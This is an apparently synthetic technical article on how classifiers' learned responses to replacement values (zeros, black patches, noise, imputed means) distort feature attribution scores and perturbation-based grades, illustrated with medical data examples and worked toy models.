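# How Classifiers' Learned Responses to Replacement Values Distort Explanation Scores

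## Attribution scores and the replacement values behind them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, a patient record or a series of sensor readings, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose calculations are too long for a person to follow, so researchers use feature attribution methods to work out which parts of an input led to a particular output. Many of these methods remove part of the input and record how the output changes. A network can't process an image with missing pixels, so these methods fill the gap with a replacement value, such as black, gray, zero, the average or random noise. The tests that grade explanations also use replacement values. If the classifier treats the replacement value as a sign of some class, both the explanation and its grade partly measure that response.

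*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A network trained on brain scans correctly labels one scan "tumor". When the researchers set patches away from the tumor to zero, which turns them black, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumor is still plainly visible.

Blacking out the patch removed nothing relevant to the diagnosis. The network receives a fixed grid of numbers and puts the zeros in a black square through the same multiplications and additions as every other pixel, whereas a person takes the square to mean "ignore this part". A blacked-out patch still has a brightness, a size and four sharp edges. Sridhar and colleagues mention in passing that some brain scans contain black patches before anyone alters them, so black patches also appear in the network's training data. They call the resulting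 problem missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how removed features are represented.

For each class $c$, a typical classifier computes a raw number $z_c$, called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An attribution score is a number that a method gives to one input feature (a pixel, word, table entry or time point) for its contribution to a prediction.

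Papers differ on whether "the prediction" means the logit or the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit in its formulas, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows either. The choice can matter because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose "tumor" and "healthy" have logits 4 and 1, so the probability of "tumor" is about 0.95. If a replacement lowers the logits to 2 and −3, the tumor logit halves but the tumor probability rises to about 0.99.

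### How the methods represent an absent feature

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the output for the class of interest, and $x'$ is a baseline, a whole reference input that is often all zeros. For a set of features $S$, the hybrid input $(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ keeps the features in $S$ and takes all the others from the baseline.

Occlusion is the simplest method. It replaces one patch $p$ and takes the drop in output as that patch's score:

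$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\bar p}, x'_p).$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on the surroundings. They moved a gray square across the image and monitored the output. Later users have often used zeros instead, so the name "occlusion" does not specify the replacement value.

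LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces many parts at once. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels and draws random on/off patterns $z$, with a 1 for each patch that stays and a 0 for each patch that turns gray. It runs the classifier on every altered image $x_z$ and fits a linear model to the outputs by minimizing

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - w \cdot z\bigr)^2,$$

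where the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for altered images that stay close to the original. The fitted coefficients $w$ are the attribution scores. For text, LIME drops words from the document. If the classifier works from word counts this is about as natural as removal gets, because a count of zero is exactly what a document without the word would have. Pixels have no equivalent.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and $v(S)$ stands for the output when only the features in $S$ are known. With $d$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

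$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

which is the average change in output when $i$ joins the features already present, taken over all orders in which the features could arrive. Everything then depends on $v$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined it as a conditional expectation, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$: the average output over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. That definition contains no fixed stand-in. It is also hard to compute, since it requires knowing how the missing features vary given the ones present. Sarpong and Commey describe two easier alternatives. One fills the gaps with values from a reference set, whatever the remaining features happen to be, and the other fills them from a single baseline, $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. The last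 version brings the replacement value back, and all of them go by the name SHAP.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, does not swap features out one by one. It moves the entire input along a straight line from the baseline to $x$ and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

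The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method therefore divides among the features the difference between the classifier's output for the real input and its output for the baseline, which might be an entirely black image. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the black image as neutral for object recognition and advise users to check that the baseline's output is close to zero. With a thousand object categories, a black image can have a probability near zero for every one of them. But if there are only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so a baseline with a probability near zero for "tumor" has a probability near 1 for "healthy".

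The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ makes the score zero wherever the input equals the baseline, whatever the network does with that pixel. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, point out that with a black baseline, integrated gradients can never mark a black pixel as important.

A small example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much the baseline matters. For the output of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients gives each feature ½ against the baseline $(0, 0)$, but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 against $(1, 0)$. Both answers are valid because they compare the input with different baselines. The usual baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues (2017) call this choice "reasonable, although arbitrary" in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*,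 reasoning that networks tend to give outputs near zero for an all-zero input.

One family of methods uses no replacement value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the plain gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes very slightly. But a gradient describes only the immediate neighborhood of the input. If the output rises with a feature and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is zero, even though the feature accounts for the entire rise. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value, which implicitly introduces a baseline of zero, as Ancona and colleagues observe.

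### Grading an explanation by replacement

Different methods give different scores for the same prediction, and there are normally no known correct scores to compare them with. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed using the classifier's own output to evaluate them. The procedure, now usually called a perturbation test, ranks the regions of an image by attribution score. It then replaces them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each replacement, leaving earlier replacements in place. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. In the paper's experiments, each region was a 9-by-9 block of pixels, the replacement was random noise, and the process stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image.

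This order is called MoRF (most relevant features first). Neural networks are sensitive to small changes, so a method can do well under MoRF by finding spots that disrupt the network, whether or not those spots hold useful information. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) takes this criticism from Ancona and colleagues. The remedy is to also run the test in the opposite order, LeRF (least relevant features first), where the output should hold steady for as long as possible.

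Schulz and colleagues proposed the area between the two curves as a single measure of quality. The idea was not wholly new. An appendix to the 2015 paper had already defined both orders and the gap between them, and used the gap mainly to compare ways of replacing pixels. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, write the degradation score (DS) for one input as

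$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\mathrm{LeRF}_i - \mathrm{MoRF}_i\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of replacement steps and $\mathrm{LeRF}_i$ and $\mathrm{MoRF}_i$ are the probabilities of the class in question after $i$ features have gone. (They also propose a class-adjusted version, with a penalty for differences between classes.)

Suppose an input has four features, and the probability runs 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 in MoRF order and 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 in LeRF order. The gaps are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0, so DS is 0.475. The last gap is zero because both orders end with every feature replaced, so both curves end at the probability the classifier gives to an input made up entirely of the replacement value.

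The score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the model's confidence in its prediction fell sharply as soon as the top-ranked features were replaced but changed little when the bottom-ranked ones were, and researchers usually conclude that the explanation found the features that matter. A score near 0 means that the order of replacement made no difference, so the ranking carries no information about the model. A score below 0 means that confidence fell more when the features ranked as irrelevant were replaced than when those ranked as relevant were, and researchers usually conclude that the explanation is wrong. When Schulz and colleagues tested two standard networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, random rankings scored 0.000 and the best methods scored a little under 0.6.

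Those figures come from rescaled probabilities. To make different networks comparable, the researchers subtracted each network's average output on fully replaced images and divided by the remaining range. The subtraction does not cancel out the network's response to the replacement value, because it removes the same constant from both curves and leaves their difference unchanged. The division then changes only the scale of that difference.

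### What both uses take for granted

A replacement value can thus enter twice, once when a method computes the scores and again when a test grades them. When a test that blackens patches grades occlusion with black patches, the scores and the test are not independent. If both use the same patches, replacement value and output, the patch that occlusion ranks first is by definition the one whose replacement lowers the output most at the first step of the MoRF test. Schulz and colleagues saw this kind of overlap in a related test, which zeroes random sets of tiles and checks whether the drop in the logit matches the sum of the tiles' scores. When few tiles were missing, occlusion with tiles of the same size did perfectly, because its scores were those drops. The advantage does not last once many patches are replaced. On the degradation score, the same method reached only 0.162 on one of the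 two networks. With plain gradients, the replacement value enters only at the grading stage.

Replacing a feature removes its old value and introduces a new one, and the output shows only the combined effect. Both uses nevertheless assume that replacement only removes information, so that any change in the output is due to what was removed. Sridhar and colleagues describe this assumption as treating removal as a neutral act. The 2015 paper's appendix already addressed the problem, describing an ideal replacement as one that removes information "without introducing spurious structures" and without moving the image far from the kind of data the network was trained on.

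The same appendix gives some early evidence that the choice of replacement affects the grade. Samek and colleagues kept the explanation method and the images fixed and varied only the replacement. Random noise produced a much larger gap between the two curves than blurring or an average color did. They concluded that noise is better at removing information, which is plausible, since the network could still recognize many of the blurred images. But noise also made the LeRF curve fall more steeply, which means replacing the regions ranked as irrelevant did more harm too. Some of that harm may come from losing real information in those regions, and some may come from the noise itself.

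The assumption can fail in two ways. First, the altered input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so that the output changes erratically. Sundararajan and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that no empirical test they could think of could separate the artifacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. Second, the replacement value may be a class cue, an input value or pattern that moves the output toward a particular class. This is harder to spot because it can produce smooth, consistent curves that seem to measure the explanation's quality.

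### The data, the model and the score

The features that distinguish the classes in the data, the features the model relies on, and the features that receive high scores are easy to confuse. A feature can distinguish the classes in a data set even if a person would consider it irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The word "Posting" has nothing to do with either subject, but it distinguished the classes in that data set because it appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

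The features a model relies on are a property of the trained network. A network may ignore a feature that separates the classes well if another feature also does so, or it may use one that nobody intended. The newsgroup classifier used the word "Posting" and reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, so an explanation that highlights this word is accurate. Schulz and colleagues make the same point about a picture of a locomotive. A map that highlights the rails may be a poor explanation, or it may be a good explanation of a network that recognizes trains by their rails.

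An attribution score depends on both the procedure and the replacement value used to compute it. Even the general form of the procedure is open to dispute. Shanklin and colleagues show that each of three common criteria for a faithful explanation can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from another.

In the brain scan, the tumor distinguishes the classes, and the network may well rely on it, since it labeled the intact scan correctly. Yet blackening healthy tissue pushed the output toward "healthy". If a single black patch has a smaller effect in the same direction as many patches together, occlusion will give that healthy tissue a positive score for "tumor", and the score will pass a perturbation test that also uses black.

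## How a classifier comes to treat a replacement value as a sign of a class

The brain-scan network's output moved toward "healthy" when researchers blackened tissue away from the tumor. Several causes could produce that response, and they call for different remedies. Black areas may have been more common in the training scans of healthy patients. Zero may be an ordinary value that occurs more often in one class. The black squares may form a shape that the network learned to associate with one of the classes. Or the altered scan may be so unlike the training data that the output falls back to a default.

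### Values that already stand for something in the training data

The clearest evidence comes from medical records. Patients don't all receive the same tests, and most learning algorithms need a number in every cell of the table, so analysts fill the gaps (they "impute" the missing values) before training. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, looked at what models learn about the filled-in numbers. They used Explainable Boosting Machines, a type of additive model:

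$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the outcome. Each curve $f_j$ depends on a single feature, so a researcher can plot it and read off the model's response to any value of that feature. The curves consist of many small decision trees, which lets them jump at a single value.

One data set recorded which pneumonia patients died. Heart rate was missing for 91% of the patients and had been entered as 0. The fitted curve for the risk of death is lowest, at −0.04, for a heart rate of zero. The data also contained no heart rates between 38 and 125, which is roughly the normal range. Chen and colleagues conclude that staff had not written down normal readings, so the zeros belong to patients with normal heart rates. Previous users of the data had not noticed the problem.

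The model had no data to learn from in the empty range, and its curve there is flat at 0.22. Suppose a new patient has a heart rate of 80, and someone "removes" this feature by setting it to 0. The log-odds of death fall by 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.26, so occlusion would count a normal heart rate as evidence that the patient will die.

The same problem appears in a second data set, from intensive care, where the mean replaced missing values. The P/F ratio measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood, and higher is better. It was missing for 60% of patients, and each gap was filled with the mean of the other patients, 323.6. The predicted risk of death declines as the ratio rises, but it also dips sharply at about 323 and then goes back up. Chen and colleagues attribute the dip to clinical habit. If color returns quickly to a pinched fingertip, clinicians assume the oxygen level is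 good and skip the measurement. Healthy patients were therefore given the same value as patients whose measured ratio was about 323, and the model predicts a low risk for both.

To see how common such dips are, the researchers wrote a program that looks for abrupt spikes in the curves at the mean. It found them in 4 of the 13 continuous features. More elaborate imputation did not solve the problem. Two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements filled in P/F ratios well below those that healthy patients would probably have had. This lowered the predicted risk for real patients across P/F ratios from 0 to 800, instead of at a single value.

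Missing measurements carry information about patients. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict from the rest of the record whether a given measurement was missing. The models scored from 69% to almost 100%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. For example, urea was more likely to be missing in patients with a normal temperature, presumably because doctors saw less reason to order the blood test.

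We can observe the model's response to the imputed value directly because the curve is part of an additive model. The reasons for the missing values are inferred from clinical practice, though they fit the curves well. The same thing could happen with images and sensor recordings. Scans from one group of patients might have wider black margins, or a machine's recordings might contain long flat stretches mainly when it is working normally. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from relying on a cue that is merely correlated with the label. But Chen and colleagues worked with tables, and a deep network has no curve for "black" to plot, so this explanation remains a plausible guess for the brain scans.

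### Zero as the average of standardized data

Many researchers standardize their data before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then represents the average value rather than darkness or silence. If missing P/F ratios were filled in with the mean before this step, they would all become exactly zero, because filling gaps with the mean doesn't change the mean. Anyone who later used zero as a replacement value would be entering the same value that marks patients whose ratio was not measured and who were probably healthy.

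Zero can also be more common in one class when no values are missing. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built artificial data sets in which they knew what distinguished the classes. In one, each series has 150 time points of random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a stretch of 60 points is raised by 1 in class 0 and by 2 in class 1. Both classes are equally common. The researchers standardized the series, so, as they point out, replacing values with zero amounts to replacing them with the mean.

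Their settings are enough to calculate how often values near zero occur if each series is standardized separately. In class 1, the raised stretch pulls the mean up to about 0.8, above most of the background and below most of the raised stretch. In class 0, the mean is about 0.4, closer to both. Standardizing sets the mean to zero, so values near zero are about 12% more common in class 0 (the probability density at zero is 0.39, compared with 0.35 in class 1). A single zero is therefore weak evidence for class 0, even though the classes are balanced.

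Baer and colleagues also tried replacing values with random noise drawn from the original background's distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This does not avoid the problem entirely, because standardization changes the background too. In class 1, the standardized background has a mean of about −0.57 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the noise no longer matches it.

These calculations describe the data and don't show that a trained network uses a 12% difference in frequency. Also, no noisy training series contains a long run of identical zeros. In their earlier paper, Baer and colleagues proposed the association between replacement values and classes as a hypothesis. They argue that if a classifier has learned to connect zero with a class, setting the important features of a member of that class to zero could strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it, however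 good the explanation is.

### Blanked regions that form a pattern

A classifier may respond to the shape and arrangement of replaced regions as well as to their value. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in ImageNet photographs and found that a standard convolutional network often switched to labels such as "crossword puzzle". A photograph with scattered black squares looks a little like a crossword. They conclude that the network seems to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of the parts of the photograph that remain.

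They observed the new labels but inferred the role of the pattern. Some of their other experiments support the inference. The results were similar when they filled the patches with the average color of the data set, with one random color per image, or with a random color for every pixel. Black is therefore not essential, which would be surprising if the network had simply learned to associate black with certain classes. The effect was also weaker with very large patches, which look less like a grid.

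Resemblance to a known object probably explains some of the wrong labels, but not all of them. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with superpixels, irregular regions that follow the contours of the image, and the network's predictions still got significantly worse, even though these regions don't form a crossword. Their edges may resemble something else the network has learned, or the images may just be too strange for it to handle.

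Unlike the case of the zero heart rates, this one does not require any blanked patches in the training photographs. The network can learn to associate rows of dark squares with crosswords just from photographs of crosswords.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the default answer

A replacement value can favor a class even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Many researchers expect networks to behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs often move toward one particular constant instead. They call it the optimal constant solution, the best answer a model could give if it had to ignore its input:

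$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If a share $\pi_c$ of the training examples belongs to class $c$, a model that always outputs the probabilities $q_c$ has an average loss of $-\sum_c \pi_c \ln q_c$. This is smallest when $q_c = \pi_c$ for every class. The default answer of a classifier is therefore the class frequencies in its training data.

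Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets. Seven contained images: everyday photographs with added corruptions, sketches and artworks of ImageNet objects, furniture in unfamiliar pictorial styles, skin lesions from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and two collections whose test images showed new subtypes of familiar classes. The eighth contained product reviews by new users. For each data set, they trained a simple program to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, and measured how unusual the new inputs were by how well it succeeded. The more unusual the inputs, the closer the networks' predictions came to the optimal constant solution. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three losses.

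One of these losses helps rule out a simpler explanation, that strange inputs just make all outputs smaller. Networks trained with it predicted both a numerical value and the uncertainty of that value. The predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became stranger, as the optimal constant solution requires.

To explain the pattern, the researchers looked inside the networks. A layer multiplies the features it receives, $\phi(x)$, by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, called the bias:

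$$W\phi(x) + b.$$

The weights respond strongly only to a limited set of feature combinations, or directions, and training inputs mostly produce features along these directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie partly outside them, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further, so the norm, or overall size, of the features shrinks noticeably in the later layers. The biases don't change with the input, so they come to dominate the output.

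We still need to explain why the biases should add up to the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero and calculated the rest of the network's output. This output, which they call the accumulation of model constants, closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found the same trends in networks with and without the usual normalization steps, and in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

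They also proved that training a simplified type of network on two classes leads to weights that respond to very few directions, so most unfamiliar inputs produce small outputs. The final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It approximates the optimal constant solution if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

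Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. For handwritten digits deliberately altered to mislead the network, known as adversarial inputs, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the default. The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces had the expected effect, but impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, made the features larger and the estimated ages higher. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

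The second exception matters for attribution because this network seems to have treated random noise, a popular replacement value, as a sign of old age.

### What reversion predicts for unequal classes

Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to class 1 and 10% to class 0. The default answer is then 0.9 for class 1, which corresponds to a bias of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ in the log-odds. In a simplified model, the log-odds of class 1 are

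$$z = s\,a + 2.2,$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the features in the intact input and $s$ is the share of it that survives the replacement. Take one input from each class, both of which the classifier initially labels correctly with a probability of 0.95. The input from class 0 needs $a \approx -5.1$ to reach this level, because its features have to overcome the bias. The input from class 1 needs only $a \approx 0.75$.

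| Share of the feature signal left | Probability of class 0 for the class 0 input | Probability of class 1 for the class 1 input |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The predicted label for the class 0 input changes once less than about 43% of the signal is left. The label for the class 1 input never changes, and its probability falls by only 0.05 in total. A perturbation test would show a large effect from replacing features in one class and almost none in the other, although the replacement weakened the features equally in both.

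If the two classes were equally common, both probabilities would fall to 0.5 in the same way. Reversion to the class frequencies alone therefore can't explain differences between classes in balanced data, such as Baer and colleagues' artificial series.

Two studies of classes of unequal size are consistent with this model. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) examined a network that detects 40 attributes in photographs of faces, such as rosy cheeks or bushy eyebrows. Many of these attributes are absent much more often than they are present. The researchers used heat maps to show which parts of a photograph contributed to each prediction. When the network predicted the rarer class, the maps mostly highlighted sensible parts of the face. When it predicted the more common class, they often highlighted only the corners of the photograph,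 or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the final bias alone produces many of the majority-class predictions. They suggest the network has learned that the corners contain no relevant features, so it activates them whatever the photograph shows and uses them as a kind of second bias. When they gave the rarer class more weight in training, the corners no longer lit up in the heat maps. This evidence is indirect, since an explanation method produced the heat maps, and it concerns ordinary faces, not altered ones. But if the majority class needs no support from the face, blanking the face should have little effect on the prediction.

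Lee and Kim (2024), in *CDMAD*, gave image classifiers a plain white picture. Classifiers trained on ten equally common classes assigned them nearly equal probabilities. When the most common class had a hundred times as many labeled examples as the rarest, the probabilities were highly uneven. Lee and Kim attribute this to the classifiers' bias toward the common classes, assuming that a white picture contains none of the features the classifiers had learned.

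### Why masked photographs can end up in unrelated classes

If a network trained on ImageNet fell back on the class frequencies in its training data when a photograph was masked, it would give each class a probability of about 0.001, because ImageNet has a thousand classes of roughly similar size. Jain and colleagues instead found that networks assign many masked photographs to a few classes unrelated to their content.

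The findings may conflict partly because they were measured differently. Kang and colleagues compared entire sets of probabilities, while Jain and colleagues counted the most probable class for each image. If "crossword puzzle" has a probability of 0.004 and every other class is near 0.001, the output is close to uniform, but Jain and colleagues' method counts the image as a crossword puzzle.

This can't be the whole explanation, because an ImageNet network assigned a high probability to one class for some blank images made up entirely of common replacement values (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025, *Back to the Baseline*). A more likely explanation is that these images still activate the learned features. Black squares have sharp edges and corners, and edges are among the first things an image network learns to detect. Masked photographs would then resemble the noisy faces more than the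 blurred ones, because their features wouldn't shrink, so the biases wouldn't dominate the prediction.

A second result from Picard and colleagues supports this. They wanted an image for which the features just before the last layer are zero, so that only the last layer's bias determines the output. None of the usual replacement values produced one, so they had a program adjust an image until the features were close to zero. The resulting images looked very different across networks. An input that is empty for a particular network is apparently quite hard to find, and it may not look empty to a person.

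Training may also matter. Lee and Kim got nearly uniform outputs from white pictures, but their networks had only ten classes and had seen heavily distorted images during training. Settling the question would require measuring the size of a network's features for masked photographs. Small features would suggest that the output comes from the biases, while large ones would suggest that the network recognizes a pattern. Kang and colleagues measured feature sizes, but their unusual inputs were sketches, artworks, rotated digits and noisy or blurred pictures, not masked ones.

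### Learned associations and accidents of extrapolation

The model learned its response to a heart rate of zero from the training data, where that value was associated with survival, so it was a valid predictor. No training patient had a normal heart rate, so the model's response there is extrapolated, and nothing in the data supports the level at which the curve continues.

An attribution score can combine a point on the curve that is based on data with one that isn't, and readers can't tell this from the score alone. For the patient with a heart rate of 80, the score of 0.26 is the difference between the point at 80, which is based on no patients, and the point at zero, which is based on 91% of them.

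A learned association and an accident of extrapolation need different remedies. For a learned association, the first step is to stop using the associated value as a replacement. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing measurements their own code, such as −1, so that they no longer coincide with real readings. The model can still learn that −1 goes with good health, however, so −1 would be a poor replacement value. For an accident of extrapolation, researchers can retrain the model on altered inputs so that it becomes familiar with them. Jain and colleagues retrained their network on photographs with half of the patches blanked at random, after which blanking patches changed its predictions much less often. Similar retraining on the heart-rate data would only weaken the association between zero and good health, because most of the original zeros would still belong to healthy patients.

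Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that scores from out-of-distribution inputs depend partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Training several networks that differ only in their seeds could therefore help show whether a response to the replacement value was learned from the data or is an accident of training. If the networks disagree about the value, the response is probably an accident. Agreement is harder to interpret, because networks that fall back on the class frequencies should all favor the same class, and Jain and colleagues found the bias from masking in several different network designs. Counting how often the replacement value occurs in each class of the training data would also help, and it doesn't require a network.

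## How a class cue raises some scores and lowers others

A model with three input features is enough to show how a response to zero changes attribution scores. It has two classes, and $z$ is the log-odds of class 1, which is the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0:

$$z = 3x_1 + b\,n_0, \qquad p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad p_0 = 1 - p_1 .$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of features that equal 0, and $b$ is the strength of the class cue. If $b = 0$, the model treats zero like any other number. If $b = -1$, each zero in the input lowers the log-odds of class 1 by 1, as might happen after training on data in which zeros were more common in class 0. Features 2 and 3 affect the output only through $n_0$.

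The inputs A = (1, 1, 1) and B = (−1, 1, 1) contain no zeros, so the cue has no effect on either prediction. The model predicts class 1 for A, where $z$ is 3, and class 0 for B, where $z$ is −3. The predicted class has a probability of 0.953 in both cases. A researcher could run the model on thousands of inputs like these without noticing the cue, which affects predictions only once a method inserts zeros.

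### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with zero and records the drop in the log-odds of the predicted class. These log-odds are $z$ for A and $-z$ for B.

| Cue and input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$, A or B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $b = -1$, A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $b = -1$, B | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Without the cue, only feature 1 gets a nonzero score. With it, setting feature 2 of A to zero lowers $z$ from 3 to 2, so feature 2 gets a score of 1. The same replacement in B lowers $z$ from −3 to −4. That raises the log-odds of class 0 from 3 to 4, so feature 2 gets −1. The scores for features 2 and 3 reflect only the model's response to the zeros, but a reader would conclude that these features support the prediction for A and count against it for B.

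The cue shifts all three scores of an input by the same amount, so feature 1 still has the highest score. But people often rank features by absolute score, which can change the order. With $b = -2$, the scores for B are 1, −2 and −2, so feature 1 ranks last. With $b = -3$, feature 1 gets a score of zero even though the prediction for B depends entirely on it.

In this example, Shapley values computed from a zero baseline equal the occlusion scores, because each zero changes $z$ by the same amount regardless of the order in which the features are added.

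### The same correct ranking, two different grades

Suppose an explanation ranks feature 1 first, feature 2 second and feature 3 third. This ranking is correct for both inputs, since features 2 and 3 are interchangeable. The perturbation test runs for two steps. In MoRF order it sets feature 1 and then feature 2 to zero, and in LeRF order it does the same to feature 3 and then feature 2. The table gives the probability of the originally predicted class after each step.

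| Cue and input | MoRF, step 1 | MoRF, step 2 | LeRF, step 1 | LeRF, step 2 | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$, A or B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.45 |
| $b = -1$, A | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.61 |
| $b = -1$, B | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.18 |

For A, replacing feature 1 removes the evidence for class 1, and the zero adds evidence against it. For B, the replacement removes the evidence for class 0, but the zero adds some back. The second MoRF step then raises the probability of class 0 back up from 0.731 to 0.881. Baer and colleagues proposed this mechanism to explain the class differences they measured in real sensor recordings. With $b = +1$ the two inputs' scores swap, so B gets 0.61 and A gets 0.18.

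The average over a test set therefore depends on the mix of classes. The mean degradation score is 0.57 if 90% of the inputs resemble A and 0.22 if 90% resemble B. Baer and colleagues warn that class imbalance can affect evaluation results in this way.

The difference arises when the softmax function converts log-odds into probabilities. After every step, the LeRF log-odds of the predicted class are exactly 3 higher than the MoRF log-odds, for both inputs and for any $b$. The cue cancels out of this gap because both orders have inserted the same number of zeros. But a gap of 3 in log-odds becomes a large gap in probability around 0.5 and a very small one near 0 or 1. For B, the cue pushes both curves toward 1, where they can differ only slightly.

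A stronger cue can therefore lower both scores. With $b = -3$, DS falls to 0.25 for A and 0.02 for B. A's score falls because both of its curves are approaching 0. We can't tell from the cue's direction alone whether a class will score above or below the 0.45 it would get without a cue.

Running the test on log-odds would solve the problem in this example, but only because every zero has the same effect regardless of position. A network that responds to the arrangement of black squares, like the one that labeled masked photographs as crossword puzzles, may respond differently to the two orders even when the number of squares is the same.

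### Integrated gradients and the baseline's own prediction

Integrated gradients divides the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features, so for a given input $x$, the class probability of the baseline $x'$ determines the sum of the scores. In the example, the baseline (0, 0, 0) has three zeros, so $z = 3b$.

The formula requires one change to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness only for continuous functions, and a count of exact zeros jumps as soon as a feature moves away from zero. The gradient doesn't include the jump, so the scores for A would add up to 0.45 whatever the value of $b$, and completeness would fail. Networks built from standard layers are continuous, so to imitate them, let the effect of each zero fade smoothly over a narrow range around zero. Let $f$ be the probability of the predicted class. The scores for A are then as follows.

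| $b$ | Probability of class 1 at the baseline | Total | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.047 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| +1 | 0.953 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The path produces this split. At the very start, all three features move away from zero together, the cue fades, and the probability moves from its baseline value to about 0.5. The features share this change equally. Over the rest of the path, only feature 1 affects the probability, so it receives the remaining 0.45.

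The total in the last row is 0 because the baseline happens to get the same probability as A, so there is no difference to explain and the positive and negative scores cancel. It doesn't mean that the model ignored the input. For B, the last two rows are swapped, so its total is 0 when $b = -1$.

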